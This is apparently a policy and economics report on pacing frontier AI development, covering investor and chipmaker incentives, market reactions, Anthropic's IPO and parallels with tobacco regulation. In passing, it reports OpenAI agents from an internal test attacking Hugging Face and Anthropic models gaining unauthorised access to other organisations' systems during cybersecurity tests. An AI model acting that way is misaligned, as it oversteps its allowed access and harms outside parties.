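Beliefs about danger probably explain more of the disagreement than market position does. In the example with a three-month lead, drawing level changes a company's expected payoff by less than a tenth. Believing that a race carries a 75 percent risk rather than a 5 percent risk changes it far more. Zuckerberg's claim that market incentives are enough suggests he is nearer the low end, where a company can prefer the race whatever its position. Executives may also adopt the belief that suits their company, and a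 public statement can't show whether the belief or the interest came first.

### Whether safety sells

Amodei's "race to the top" would make safety "something on which AI companies compete". If customers rewarded caution enough, a developer could slow down without losing the contest. In Gan's baseline, arriving six weeks late lowers a company's odds against each rival by about 11 percent. A reputation for safety would have to raise those reduced odds by about 12 percent to compensate.

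Zuckerberg is right that customers will pay for safety that protects them. If an agent deletes files or spends money without permission, its user bears the damage and can choose another product next time. Customers have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company that wasn't using them, and they came from a test that no customer could see. Market pressure can therefore make products obedient while leaving most of the risk to outsiders in place.

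The available evidence doesn't suggest that customers punish companies heavily for safety incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer, yet GPT-6 Astra was successful enough in September for Anthropic to consider a response. This is only one case, and OpenAI might have sold more without the attack. Anthropic's success could mean that customers reward safety, but they may simply prefer its models.

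Amodei says that rivals almost always respond when recruits turn them down over a responsible practice, but that customers have a similar effect only "sometimes". He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, so safety has not always been good for its business.

The evidence on recruits is better but comes mainly from the company that benefits. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a safety practice because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, and that this would mislead its rivals about what attracts staff. High pay also attracts staff. The signatures under *Pacing the Frontier* show that many employees, including some at companies whose chief executives oppose a slowdown, care about the speed of development. Signing doesn't show that they would change employers or accept lower pay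 over it.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one for better safety practices and one for superintelligence. Since Amodei accepts that a company can also lead by example from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence of being first is worth the extra speed. Amodei argues that the leader influences other companies more. Nobody has measured how much more, so it is unclear how much influence Anthropic would lose by letting a rival pass it.

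Companies can also sell safety by calling their rivals dangerous, as Mensch did. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei, speaking at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in September, called this tempting but said a company should examine its own record after a competitor's accident. When companies compete on safety records, a developer that reports its own accidents gives its rivals something to use against it in their marketing. Compulsory reporting would reduce that disadvantage because every developer would have to disclose its accidents.

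## Investors and chipmakers: who gains and who loses from slower development

Frontier developers spend money from investors and lenders, who don't all want AI development to move at the same speed. A slowdown would affect a fund that bought shares in a developer differently from a bank that lent it money or a company that sells it chips. Some investors have several of these roles at once.

### What each financier can win or lose

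Suppose a developer can either race, which gives its investors a 5 percent chance of a hundredfold return, or develop more slowly, which gives them a 50 percent chance of a sixfold return. If either plan fails, they lose their whole investment. A venture fund, which buys shares in young companies, can lose no more than that. Racing returns an average of $5 per dollar invested and slower development returns $3, so the fund prefers racing despite a 95 percent chance of losing its money.

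A lender gets back at most its loan plus interest. If the developer owes $1.10 for each dollar borrowed, the lender can expect to be repaid an average of 5.5 cents per dollar lent under racing and 55 cents under slower development. It strongly prefers slower development, although it wouldn't lend under either plan without collateral or a guarantor.

The venture fund would switch from racing to slower development if the slower path could return elevenfold, which would raise its expected value to $5.50. But the fund loses the same dollar whether the developer goes bankrupt or causes a catastrophe, so the hazard externality distorts investors' choices as well as developers'.

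A venture investor who sells early can miss an enormous gain. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, owned roughly 8 percent of Anthropic and sold it in 2024 for $884 million. At Anthropic's valuation in November 2026, 8 percent of the company was worth $120 billion, though share issues after the sale would have reduced the estate's portion. Venture firms depend on rare, enormous successes, which may help explain why one of them, Andreessen Horowitz, worries so much about government policy. The firm also funds political groups that campaign on AI.

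Lenders to AI companies look for protection instead. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter from capefearadvisors, gives the example of a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of its debt of about $35 billion, so most of the lenders' risk depends on Broadcom's finances rather than Anthropic's. Broadcom could lose orders if AI companies slowed down, but it could also have to pay the lenders if racing bankrupted Anthropic.

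An insurer collects the same premium however well AI does. If it charges $5 million for $100 million of cover, it loses money on average once the chance of a full claim exceeds 5 percent. Insurers should therefore favour testing and caution, but only to avoid losses within their policy limits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and potentially the whole industry, could cover. Anthropic would have to pay for the uninsured damage until its money ran out, and the victims would bear the rest.

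Chipmakers earn more when developers build more, regardless of which developer wins. Developers as a group gain nothing from racing each other, but chipmakers benefit if the race leads developers to buy more chips.

An index fund owns shares in most large listed companies. An investor who owned equal parts of Gan's three developers wouldn't care which one won, and would lose all three holdings in a catastrophe. That investor would accept delay as readily as the companies would under a universal rule. Real index funds are less favourable to a slowdown, because they also own chipmakers. They also can't buy OpenAI, which isn't listed.

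Cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon buy chips, rent out computing power and build their own models. Some also own stakes in rivals. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, and Augment cites a report that roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from the rising value of their Anthropic stakes. Google therefore competes with Anthropic, supplies it and profits when its value rises. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have also invested in Anthropic.

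### The market on 14 September 2026

Amodei published his first pacing essay on a Saturday. When markets opened on Monday 14 September, chip shares fell, while shares in three of the largest chip buyers rose. The table combines morning prices from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) with later figures from *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (CBS News, 2026), *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026) and the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026).

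| Company | Connection to AI | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | −3.4% at the close |
| Broadcom | Sells AI chips | −4.8% at the close |
| Micron | Sells memory chips | −5.3% at the close |
| ASML | Sells chipmaking machines | −6% in Europe |
| SoftBank | Owns part of OpenAI | −13% |
| Alphabet (Google) | Buys chips, builds models | Almost +2% in the morning |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, builds models | +1.6% in the morning |
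| Meta | Buys chips, builds models | About +1.4% in the morning |
| Amazon | Buys chips, builds models | About −1.6% in the morning |

The fall cut Nvidia's market value by $176.6 billion, to $5.08 trillion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dropped 0.5 percent, so a fund tracking it lost about a seventh as much, in percentage terms, as Nvidia's shareholders.

Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI infrastructure far more than those that buy it. He argued that cloud companies could stop adding data centres if progress slowed and collect returns on the ones they already had. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which let its cash flow surge.

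For example, a cloud company that earns $100 billion in cash a year and spends $80 billion of it on data centres has $20 billion left. If it cuts construction spending by a quarter, it has $40 billion left, while its suppliers lose $20 billion in sales. The company may grow more slowly later, so its shareholders gain only if the extra capacity would have earned less than it cost.

Luria predicted that the cloud companies would "all stop building data centers". If only one of them cut construction, it could lose customers to its rivals.

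The analyst Dan Ives expected the opposite. He said that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and Chinese companies wouldn't slow at all. On that view, Nvidia's sales would hold up. Meta's shares could have risen because investors expected it to save money or because they expected it to catch up, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

### Why the prices prove little

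Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. Roytburg notes that oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5 percent, and markets increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. These pressures could explain a general fall in share prices, but less easily why Alphabet and Microsoft rose. The difference between how chipmakers' and their customers' shares moved is therefore better evidence of how investors viewed a slowdown than the size of Nvidia's fall.

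But a similar gap had opened in July, when investors were moving money from chips to software. An index of chip shares fell 12 percent over two sessions while the Dow Jones index of large American companies hit a record (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*).

Nvidia's shares had also been falling before the essay. According to Yicai, they lost 8.3 percent over the five sessions that ended on 14 September, so they had dropped about 5 percent in the first four. Other researchers had warned about AI safety that week, so fear of a slowdown may have caused some of the earlier fall too. The loss on 14 September was two fifths of the $441.5 billion in market value that Nvidia had gained in one day in late August, after forecasting strong sales.

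Even if investors were reacting only to Amodei, a share price reflects both how likely they think a slowdown is and how much damage they expect it to do. A 10 percent chance of Nvidia losing a third of its value would lower its share price by about 3.3 percent, as would a one-in-three chance of it losing 10 percent. Luria himself doubted that a slowdown had begun, because no developer had announced a moratorium on training. President Trump called the fears a hoax the same day, which made a compulsory slowdown less likely.

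Some of the losses soon reversed. AMD, another chipmaker, had fallen 4.4 percent on Monday but regained 3.5 percent on Tuesday, according to International Business Times' *AMD Shares Rebound 3.48% as Chip Stocks Recover* (2026). dpa-AFX's *AKTIEN IM FOKUS* (2026) reported that European chip shares were still recovering on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. Ruberry's *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings* (2026) reported that investors sold AI shares again in October because they doubted the boom could last, then returned to chipmakers.

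### What Nvidia stands to lose

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed slowing down from the start. He advised companies to "run as fast as you can" at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, the day Amodei repeated his appeal for slower development there. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), quoting the Guardian, reports that Huang saw no need for new regulation. He thought AI companies should wait to release a product until they know it is safe. But an internal model led the attack on Hugging Face, so holding back releases would not have prevented it.

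Nvidia's Jensen Huang praised the courage of an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety and spoken out, but said the panic was based on a false choice between fast innovation and safety. A week earlier, he had said cybersecurity was probably the next big use of AI, because companies would need AI to defend themselves against AI. If he is right, Nvidia would sell more chips.

Nvidia had told investors to expect revenue growth of about 70 percent in its 2028 financial year. If it grew by half that rate, its revenue would be 21 percent lower than planned. Suppose slower development permanently reduced Nvidia's value by 20 percent, or about $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would destroy the whole company. A shareholder who put the risk of catastrophe from racing below 20 percent would expect to lose money from the slowdown, even if it removed that risk completely. Amodei estimates the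 chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, so someone could accept his lower figure and still have a financial reason to side with Huang.

Nvidia's losses would depend heavily on what a rule limited. A cap on the share of computing power that developers use for capability research would let them buy just as many chips and use more of them for safety work or for customers. Blocking a dangerous model might also have little effect on sales. But a freeze on total computing power, which would make a long pause easier to sustain, would directly reduce Nvidia's sales.

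### OpenAI waits while Anthropic sells shares

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He said that safety made this "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also defended OpenAI's complicated governance, which a non-profit and a for-profit entity share, saying the company has to be able to make decisions that aren't obviously in its shareholders' interest.

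OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. In June the *New York Times* had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, mainly because SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September. Altman's safety explanation is plausible, but the decision doesn't show whether it is true, since OpenAI might have waited anyway.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share offering to the US Securities and Exchange Commission at the start of June, which it said gave it the option to go public. Within days it suggested that the world might benefit from an enforceable global slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted the timing and reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or making its products attractive by calling them dangerous.

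Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, made a similar accusation against the whole industry in September. He called the appeals for a slowdown self-serving and said that warnings of danger create hype before share offerings and might also hide growth that was already slowing. Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, but its revenue still rose 45 percent in three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Burry's theory also doesn't fit OpenAI well, because Altman joined the calls for a slowdown just after giving up a share offering that hype would have helped.

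On 18 November Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78, raising $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Existing shareholders sold only 2.4 percent of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic (2026). The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price the next day (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*).

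Two investors who had urged caution gave financial reasons and didn't mention safety. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found Anthropic's valuation "too rich" given how little anyone knew about the size of the market or how well the company could defend its position. Ken Fisher of Fisher Investments said buyers often get a better price long after a company goes public.

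### What Anthropic told its investors

A company selling shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, and in them the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

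Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits over undisclosed dangers. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of how worried its executives are. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

In the passages on strategy, Anthropic admits that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims it would lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. If Anthropic means what it says, it would race in the absence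 of a rule but might still welcome one that bound its rivals.

Five weeks later Anthropic delayed its next training run on its own. Nolan reported that its shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened. In Gan's baseline, arriving six weeks late would reduce a company's expected payoff by about 4 percent if its investors ignored the danger. Investors may have thought the delay was too short for Anthropic to lose its lead. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, which would imply a very capable model. The rise shows that a company can announce a short delay without its shares collapsing, but it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a long one.

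### How far a board can go

Directors of an ordinary American company have a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders. They may delay an unsafe product to protect the company's long-term value, as Meta did with its Muse agent, but they have a harder time justifying giving up profits purely to protect outsiders. If a law required the slowdown, they wouldn't have to justify it to shareholders, so even a board willing to slow down has a reason to prefer a law to acting alone.

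Anthropic's board has more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' interests with its mission, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But this duty doesn't require the board to slow development. Amodei believes that a safety-focused company does the most good at the frontier, so the directors could defend either faster or slower development as serving the mission.

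Who controls the board may matter more than how its duties are worded. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) treated founder control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust as open questions that could change its assessment of Anthropic. The trust has five members with no financial interest in the company and holds a special class of shares. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus shows that the founders will largely run the company through their own special share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust takes over if enough founders leave. Mowshowitz considers the trust a sound governance body, but not one focused on AI safety.

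New shareholders therefore have little power to force Anthropic to race or slow down. Its suppliers and lenders have stronger claims, because a public benefit corporation has to pay its debts like any other company. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, about 11 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, which might force Anthropic to repay debts early and cut off its access to computing power.

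Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering and raised about $79 billion for itself, which together cover a little over a quarter of those commitments. It could survive a pause in training if it kept selling its existing models, since the computing power used for training can also serve customers. Its survival would be at risk if those customers left for a rival that had kept improving its models.

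The contracts also differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. It rents capacity from SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. It has leased space at a data-centre campus in Kentucky for 20 years. A board that expected to slow down would try to sign more contracts like the one with SpaceX, and would probably have to pay extra for the right to cancel.

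## Cigarette makers: united on one rule, split over the next

Statements about pacing AI are only months old, and the discussions behind them are still private. Cigarette makers have left a much longer record, and litigation has made millions of pages of their internal documents public. In 1969 they jointly asked Congress to help them stop advertising on television and radio. Forty years later they split over a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco.

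### Why no company could stop advertising alone

By 1969 cigarette commercials brought American broadcasters about $225 million a year, according to Time's *Tobacco*. The commercials seem mostly to have moved smokers from one brand to another. Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told the Senate much the same. He had an interest in saying so, since Congress worried that commercials drew children into smoking. But *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) also found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand before or after 1971, although it did stimulate competition between companies before the ban.

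Suppose two companies share a profit of 100 before advertising costs, and each can spend 20 on commercials. If both advertise or neither does, they split the profit evenly. If only one advertises, it gets 80 percent. From 1968, advertising had a further cost, because broadcasters that carried cigarette commercials also had to carry anti-smoking messages free of charge. In the second row of the table, each company that advertises triggers messages that reduce the shared profit by 10.

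| | Only this company advertises | Neither advertises | Both advertise | Only the rival advertises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without anti-smoking messages | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| With anti-smoking messages | 52 | 50 | 20 | 18 |

Both rows are prisoner's dilemmas. The messages raise the value of stopping together from 20 to 30 for each company, but a company that stops alone still loses. Judge J. Skelly Wright described the real companies' position the same way in his dissent in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), a U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia case about the advertising ban. He wrote that every dollar they spent on commercials put more anti-smoking messages on the air, yet no company could stop advertising for fear of losing ground to the others.

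The government had helped the industry end an earlier advertising contest. For decades, companies had claimed that their brands were easier on the throat or lower in tar. According to a 1986 article in *Regulation*, these claims helped smaller companies take customers from larger ones but constantly reminded smokers of the symptoms they feared. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) eventually arranged a halt to tar and nicotine advertising. Share prices rose in response, and large companies did better than small ones, according to *The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market*.

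### The offer of July 1969

By 1969 the cigarette makers expected regulators to act if the industry didn't. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had proposed to ban broadcast cigarette commercials, and the FTC was preparing to require health warnings in all cigarette advertising.

On 22 July, Cullman told a Senate subcommittee that the nine American manufacturers were ready to stop advertising on television and radio together. They would stop at the end of the year if the broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts ran out. They also asked for protection from antitrust law, a request Wright's dissent cites to page 78 of the hearing record, *Cigarette Advertising and Labeling* (U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, 1969). The dissent explains that the companies wanted to agree among themselves without risking prosecution for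 restraint of trade. Time reported that they also feared broadcasters would sue them for triple damages.

Broadcasters were in much the same position as chipmakers are today, because they earned income from what the companies spent competing with each other. They had proposed phasing out cigarette commercials over three years, and their trade association was determined to fight any antitrust exemption.

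Congress banned the commercials instead of letting the companies agree to drop them. The *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969* (1970) made it illegal to advertise cigarettes on television or radio after 1 January 1971, about three months later than the manufacturers' own deadline. It also delayed the FTC's plans and barred states from regulating cigarette advertising and packaging more strictly. Six radio companies sued to overturn the ban and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The majority found that Congress had good reason to treat broadcasting differently from print, because commercials reached children who couldn't yet read.

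### What the companies gained from the ban

*The impact of advertising regulation on industry* reports that advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. In its model of competition between the companies, 74 percent of the recovery came from changes in the industry over time and 26 percent from learning, presumably about how to use the remaining media. The chairman of American Brands, which made Lucky Strike, had predicted in 1969 that competition for sales would move to other media.

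The evidence on profits is mixed. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, compared several measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had weakened it. Industry profits also rose. An early study of share prices also found that investors gained, but Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, repeated the analysis and got results that conflicted with the earlier ones. Share prices are hard to interpret because investors learned about the ban in stages, from the FCC's proposal to the manufacturers' offer and the final law. Some may also have expected the companies to spend their advertising savings elsewhere.

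A ban on commercials could also protect existing brands from new ones. Mother Jones claims that Cullman saw this as the main attraction, because launching a brand without television would be prohibitively expensive. In line with that account, *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers were significantly more likely to stay with their usual brand after the ban. But it also found that they had become more sensitive to price, so a new brand could still compete by charging less.

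The companies' market shares still shifted after the ban. Reynolds was the largest American cigarette maker when the commercials ended, but Philip Morris overtook it in the 1980s. If any Reynolds executives supported the ban in 1969 to protect the company's rank, it ultimately failed to do so.

### Did the companies want to silence the anti-smoking messages?

Wright thought the industry mainly wanted to get the anti-smoking messages off the air. Broadcasters had to give the messages free time only while they ran cigarette commercials, so most of the messages would disappear once the commercials stopped. According to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, the rule had required one anti-smoking message for every four cigarette commercials.

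The messages appear to have worked. Cigarette consumption per person fell an average of 1.6 percent a year between 1964 and 1970, but 2.6 percent a year in the last three of those years, when the messages were running, according to an article published by the Cato Institute. Total American consumption fell 3.7 percent, from 549.2 billion cigarettes in 1967 to 528.9 billion in 1969.

Cigarette consumption rose to 536.4 billion in 1970 and was heading for 546 billion in 1971. Wright's argument relied on this recovery, which he attributed to the end of the free anti-smoking messages. But he dated their end to 1 January 1970, a year too early. Both the commercials and the messages stayed on the air throughout 1970, so their disappearance can't explain the first year of the recovery. Britain banned cigarette commercials from television in 1965, and sales there also dipped and then reached new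 highs, although American broadcasting rules didn't apply. Economists still disagree about whether the American ban raised or lowered smoking.

The companies' behaviour after the law passed is better evidence for Wright's view of their motives. With their own commercials about to end, they argued that stations broadcasting anti-smoking messages should have to give them time to reply. The FCC refused, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit also ruled against them in *Larus & Brother Co., Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1971). If the companies had left television only to save money, they would have had less reason to fight over what others broadcast there.

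The cigarette makers' 1969 offer to end their commercials served two motives, saving money and silencing critics. A law that ended the commercials but kept the free anti-smoking messages would have saved the companies money without silencing their critics. The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, wanted broadcasters to keep giving the messages free time, but Congress didn't require it.

### Philip Morris asks for regulation

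The large cigarette makers stayed united for most of the next three decades. In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over tobacco, and Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued to stop it. In 1997 the major companies agreed to a settlement with state governments that would have given the agency limited powers. The proposal included an antitrust exemption, which the FTC called unjustifiable because it would make it easier for the companies to coordinate and might let them raise prices by more than their settlement payments. Congress never approved the deal.

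In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco. Philip Morris had won the case, but soon afterwards it began asking Congress to give the FDA that authority.

In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone use about 3,000 internal company documents to reconstruct why Philip Morris sought regulation. In public, the company said it would benefit from knowing the rules. Before giving a more detailed explanation, it tested several on 12 focus groups, which found business reasons more believable than moral ones. An internal memo then listed "stability, predictability and uniformity" as core messages, along with making sure that only informed adults chose to smoke.

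Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, gave the board a different emphasis in March 2001, saying that regulation would help Philip Morris become a normal, legitimate corporation again. Nearly half of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of the company, which hurt its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. A poll it commissioned that month found that telling people it supported FDA regulation cut unfavourable opinion from 50 to 35 percent. The company also thought regulation was inevitable and expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one.

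A message can be true even if a company chose it because it tested well. Philip Morris's demands show that it did want to limit what a regulator could do. In 2001 it asked for a law under which:

- the FDA could not remove nicotine entirely or make cigarettes taste unappealing;
- warnings would be text only and cover a quarter of the pack;
- companies could go on calling cigarettes "light";
- the FDA would judge a less harmful product by its benefit to individual smokers, even if its launch led fewer people to quit.

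Philip Morris also insisted on keeping a clause in a 1965 law that courts had interpreted as blocking some lawsuits against cigarette makers. When a Senate draft proposed repealing the clause, the company's chief lobbyist promised to "do everything in our power to kill this bill". The company was willing to give up regulation to keep this protection, which is better evidence of its priorities than the public campaign.

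Plans for new products mattered too. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* describes a 1999 presentation that called harm reduction a critical regulatory issue and recommended working with regulators on how to measure it. A company that developed a less harmful cigarette would need someone credible to confirm its claim of reduced harm. Philip Morris later listed guidance on such claims among its reasons for supporting a bill, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*.

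The documents reveal less about the final law. McDaniel and Malone worked mostly from documents dated 2000 and 2001 and had none from 2004, when Philip Morris backed a stricter bill that leading health groups also supported.

### Why Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill

The Senate passed the 2004 bill, and the House passed a similar one in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). The version that became law in June 2009 gave the FDA power over how companies make and market tobacco products.

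By then Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and Reynolds a little over a quarter. Reynolds and Lorillard, the third-largest company, said that restrictions on new products would lock in the market share of Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, according to Snus News (2009). Some opponents called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". An analyst quoted by Oneindia (2007) said that Reynolds didn't want the market frozen while its Camel brand had only 10 percent of it.

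The argument is plausible. If every company has to advertise less, smokers have fewer reasons to switch, which benefits the company with the most smokers. Convenience Store News' *R.J. Reynolds Lobbies Against Tobacco Bill* reported that Reynolds had said for years that the marketing limits would prevent it from gaining share. The other way for a smaller company to grow was through new products, and Reynolds argued in a statement quoted by CSP Daily News that the bill would create "insurmountable barriers" to less harmful ones. Philip Morris, by contrast, said federal standards would help manufacturers reduce harm. Each could have been right about its own situation, since a company with half the market can more easily afford a long approval process.

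Reynolds said it could accept federal oversight under a law that kept tobacco legal and acceptable to consumers, and that let companies advertise to adults and develop new products. Philip Morris had asked for similar conditions in 2001. The companies therefore disagreed less about whether the FDA should regulate tobacco than about which restrictions they could tolerate.

A Philip Morris lawyer told a member of Congress that its rivals' opposition was useful because it would stop people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco". The company also tried to hide how much it favoured two of the bills it had helped to write.

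Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued in August 2009 to block parts of the new law. They argued that its larger warnings and its limits on describing some products as less risky violated their freedom of speech. Altria didn't join them, although it also had concerns about the marketing restrictions. If the lawsuit succeeded, Altria would benefit without damaging the reputation it had worked to repair. Edward Sweda, a lawyer for a group that supports lawsuits against the industry, told Claims Journal that he doubted the case would succeed (*Reynolds, Others Sue to Stop Parts of U.S. Tobacco Law*, 2009). He pointed out that the companies had already accepted some advertising limits in a 1998 settlement with the states.

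Health researchers also disagreed about the law. *Compromise or Capitulation?* warned that the law overrode state rules on product standards. It also warned that the law required the FDA to consider whether a regulation was technically achievable or would increase smuggling, which would give the industry grounds for years of lawsuits.

### What had changed by 2009

The simplest explanation for the split is that Philip Morris had pulled far ahead. In 1969 several large manufacturers were competing for smokers, and any of them could hope to gain market share. By 2009, rules that made it harder to win customers from a rival protected Philip Morris and held back the other companies.

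The threat from lawsuits had also grown, because in the late 1990s the companies faced claims from state governments as well as smokers. Philip Morris had the most to gain from looking responsible because it was the largest company and had the best-known brand. It later argued in court that its support for FDA regulation proved it had changed.

But the two laws were also very different, so this history doesn't show that companies inevitably split as an industry matures. The 1970 law imposed a simple advertising ban on every company on a fixed date, which removed a cost along with a way of competing. The 2009 law gave the FDA ongoing power to regulate products, including ones nobody had invented yet, so each company had to guess how future decisions would affect its own plans. The industry might have split over an FDA bill even in 1969, and a simple advertising ban might have divided it less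 in 2009.

### How an AI race differs from an advertising contest

The cigarette makers' 1969 offer and AI companies' calls for a slowdown are similar requests, though the competition in the two industries is less alike. In both cases, rivals said they would stop if everyone did, and wanted protection from antitrust law so that they could coordinate.

| | Broadcast cigarette advertising | Frontier AI development |
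|---|---|---|
| What the contest produces | Mostly movement of smokers between brands | More capable models, which create new uses and customers |
| Cost of a joint halt to the industry | Little, and it saves the spending | Profit from capabilities that arrive later |
| Rivals outside an American rule | None on American stations | Chinese developers |
| How to detect cheating | Watch television | Inspect the company |
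| Who suffers the harm | Mainly smokers | Users, outsiders and potentially the companies themselves |

The first difference matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model because the hazard level at which companies prefer a joint slowdown depends on the profit growth they would give up. If one company's progress merely took profit from the other, as cigarette commercials seem to have done, they would give up no joint growth and that hazard level would fall to zero. Cigarette makers could therefore want a halt without believing in any danger. An AI company that expects large profits from new capabilities needs a stronger reason, such as fear of a catastrophe. Doctorow argues that AI companies want to escape the cost of competing, which would make them more like the cigarette makers, but only if the savings exceed the profits they would postpone.

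Foreign competition makes the AI case harder still. The television advertising ban also applied to foreign cigarette makers advertising to Americans, but an American slowdown wouldn't bind Chinese developers.

Cigarette advertising returned in other media, and a narrow limit on AI could shift spending in a similar way. If a rule capped only the computing power used for training, companies would have reason to put more money into better training methods or into getting more from existing models. That might be an improvement if this work were safer, but cigarette makers ended up spending more than before to advertise a product that was just as harmful.

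A pacing rule that kept companies in their current order would resemble the 2009 law more than the advertising ban. Mistral's complaint that incumbents want regulation to favour them is close to what Reynolds said about Altria. But the 2009 law's marketing limits applied to Reynolds's Camel as well as Altria's Marlboro, whereas a pacing rule that bound only companies at or near the frontier would let the ones behind catch up. Reynolds would probably have much preferred a law that restricted only brands with more than a third of the market.

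Philip Morris's lobbying also suggests that the clauses AI companies defend in a bill can be evidence of their motives. The company would have let its own bill fail rather than lose a clause that shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei's outline would instead keep developers liable even when they comply and leave states free to add requirements. These proposals would be much stronger evidence if Anthropic's lobbyists defended them while Congress was drafting a bill, particularly if the bill couldn't pass unless they were removed.

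## Refrigerant and car makers: how a common position broke up

In both the refrigerant and car industries, companies within each industry resisted regulation together for years before their common position broke up. Both industries had a cleaner product to offer when the rules tightened, but AI companies have no comparable product.

### What American limits cost DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of DuPont's strategy written with help from company officials.

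In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Until then, it wanted regulators to wait, and it warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans.

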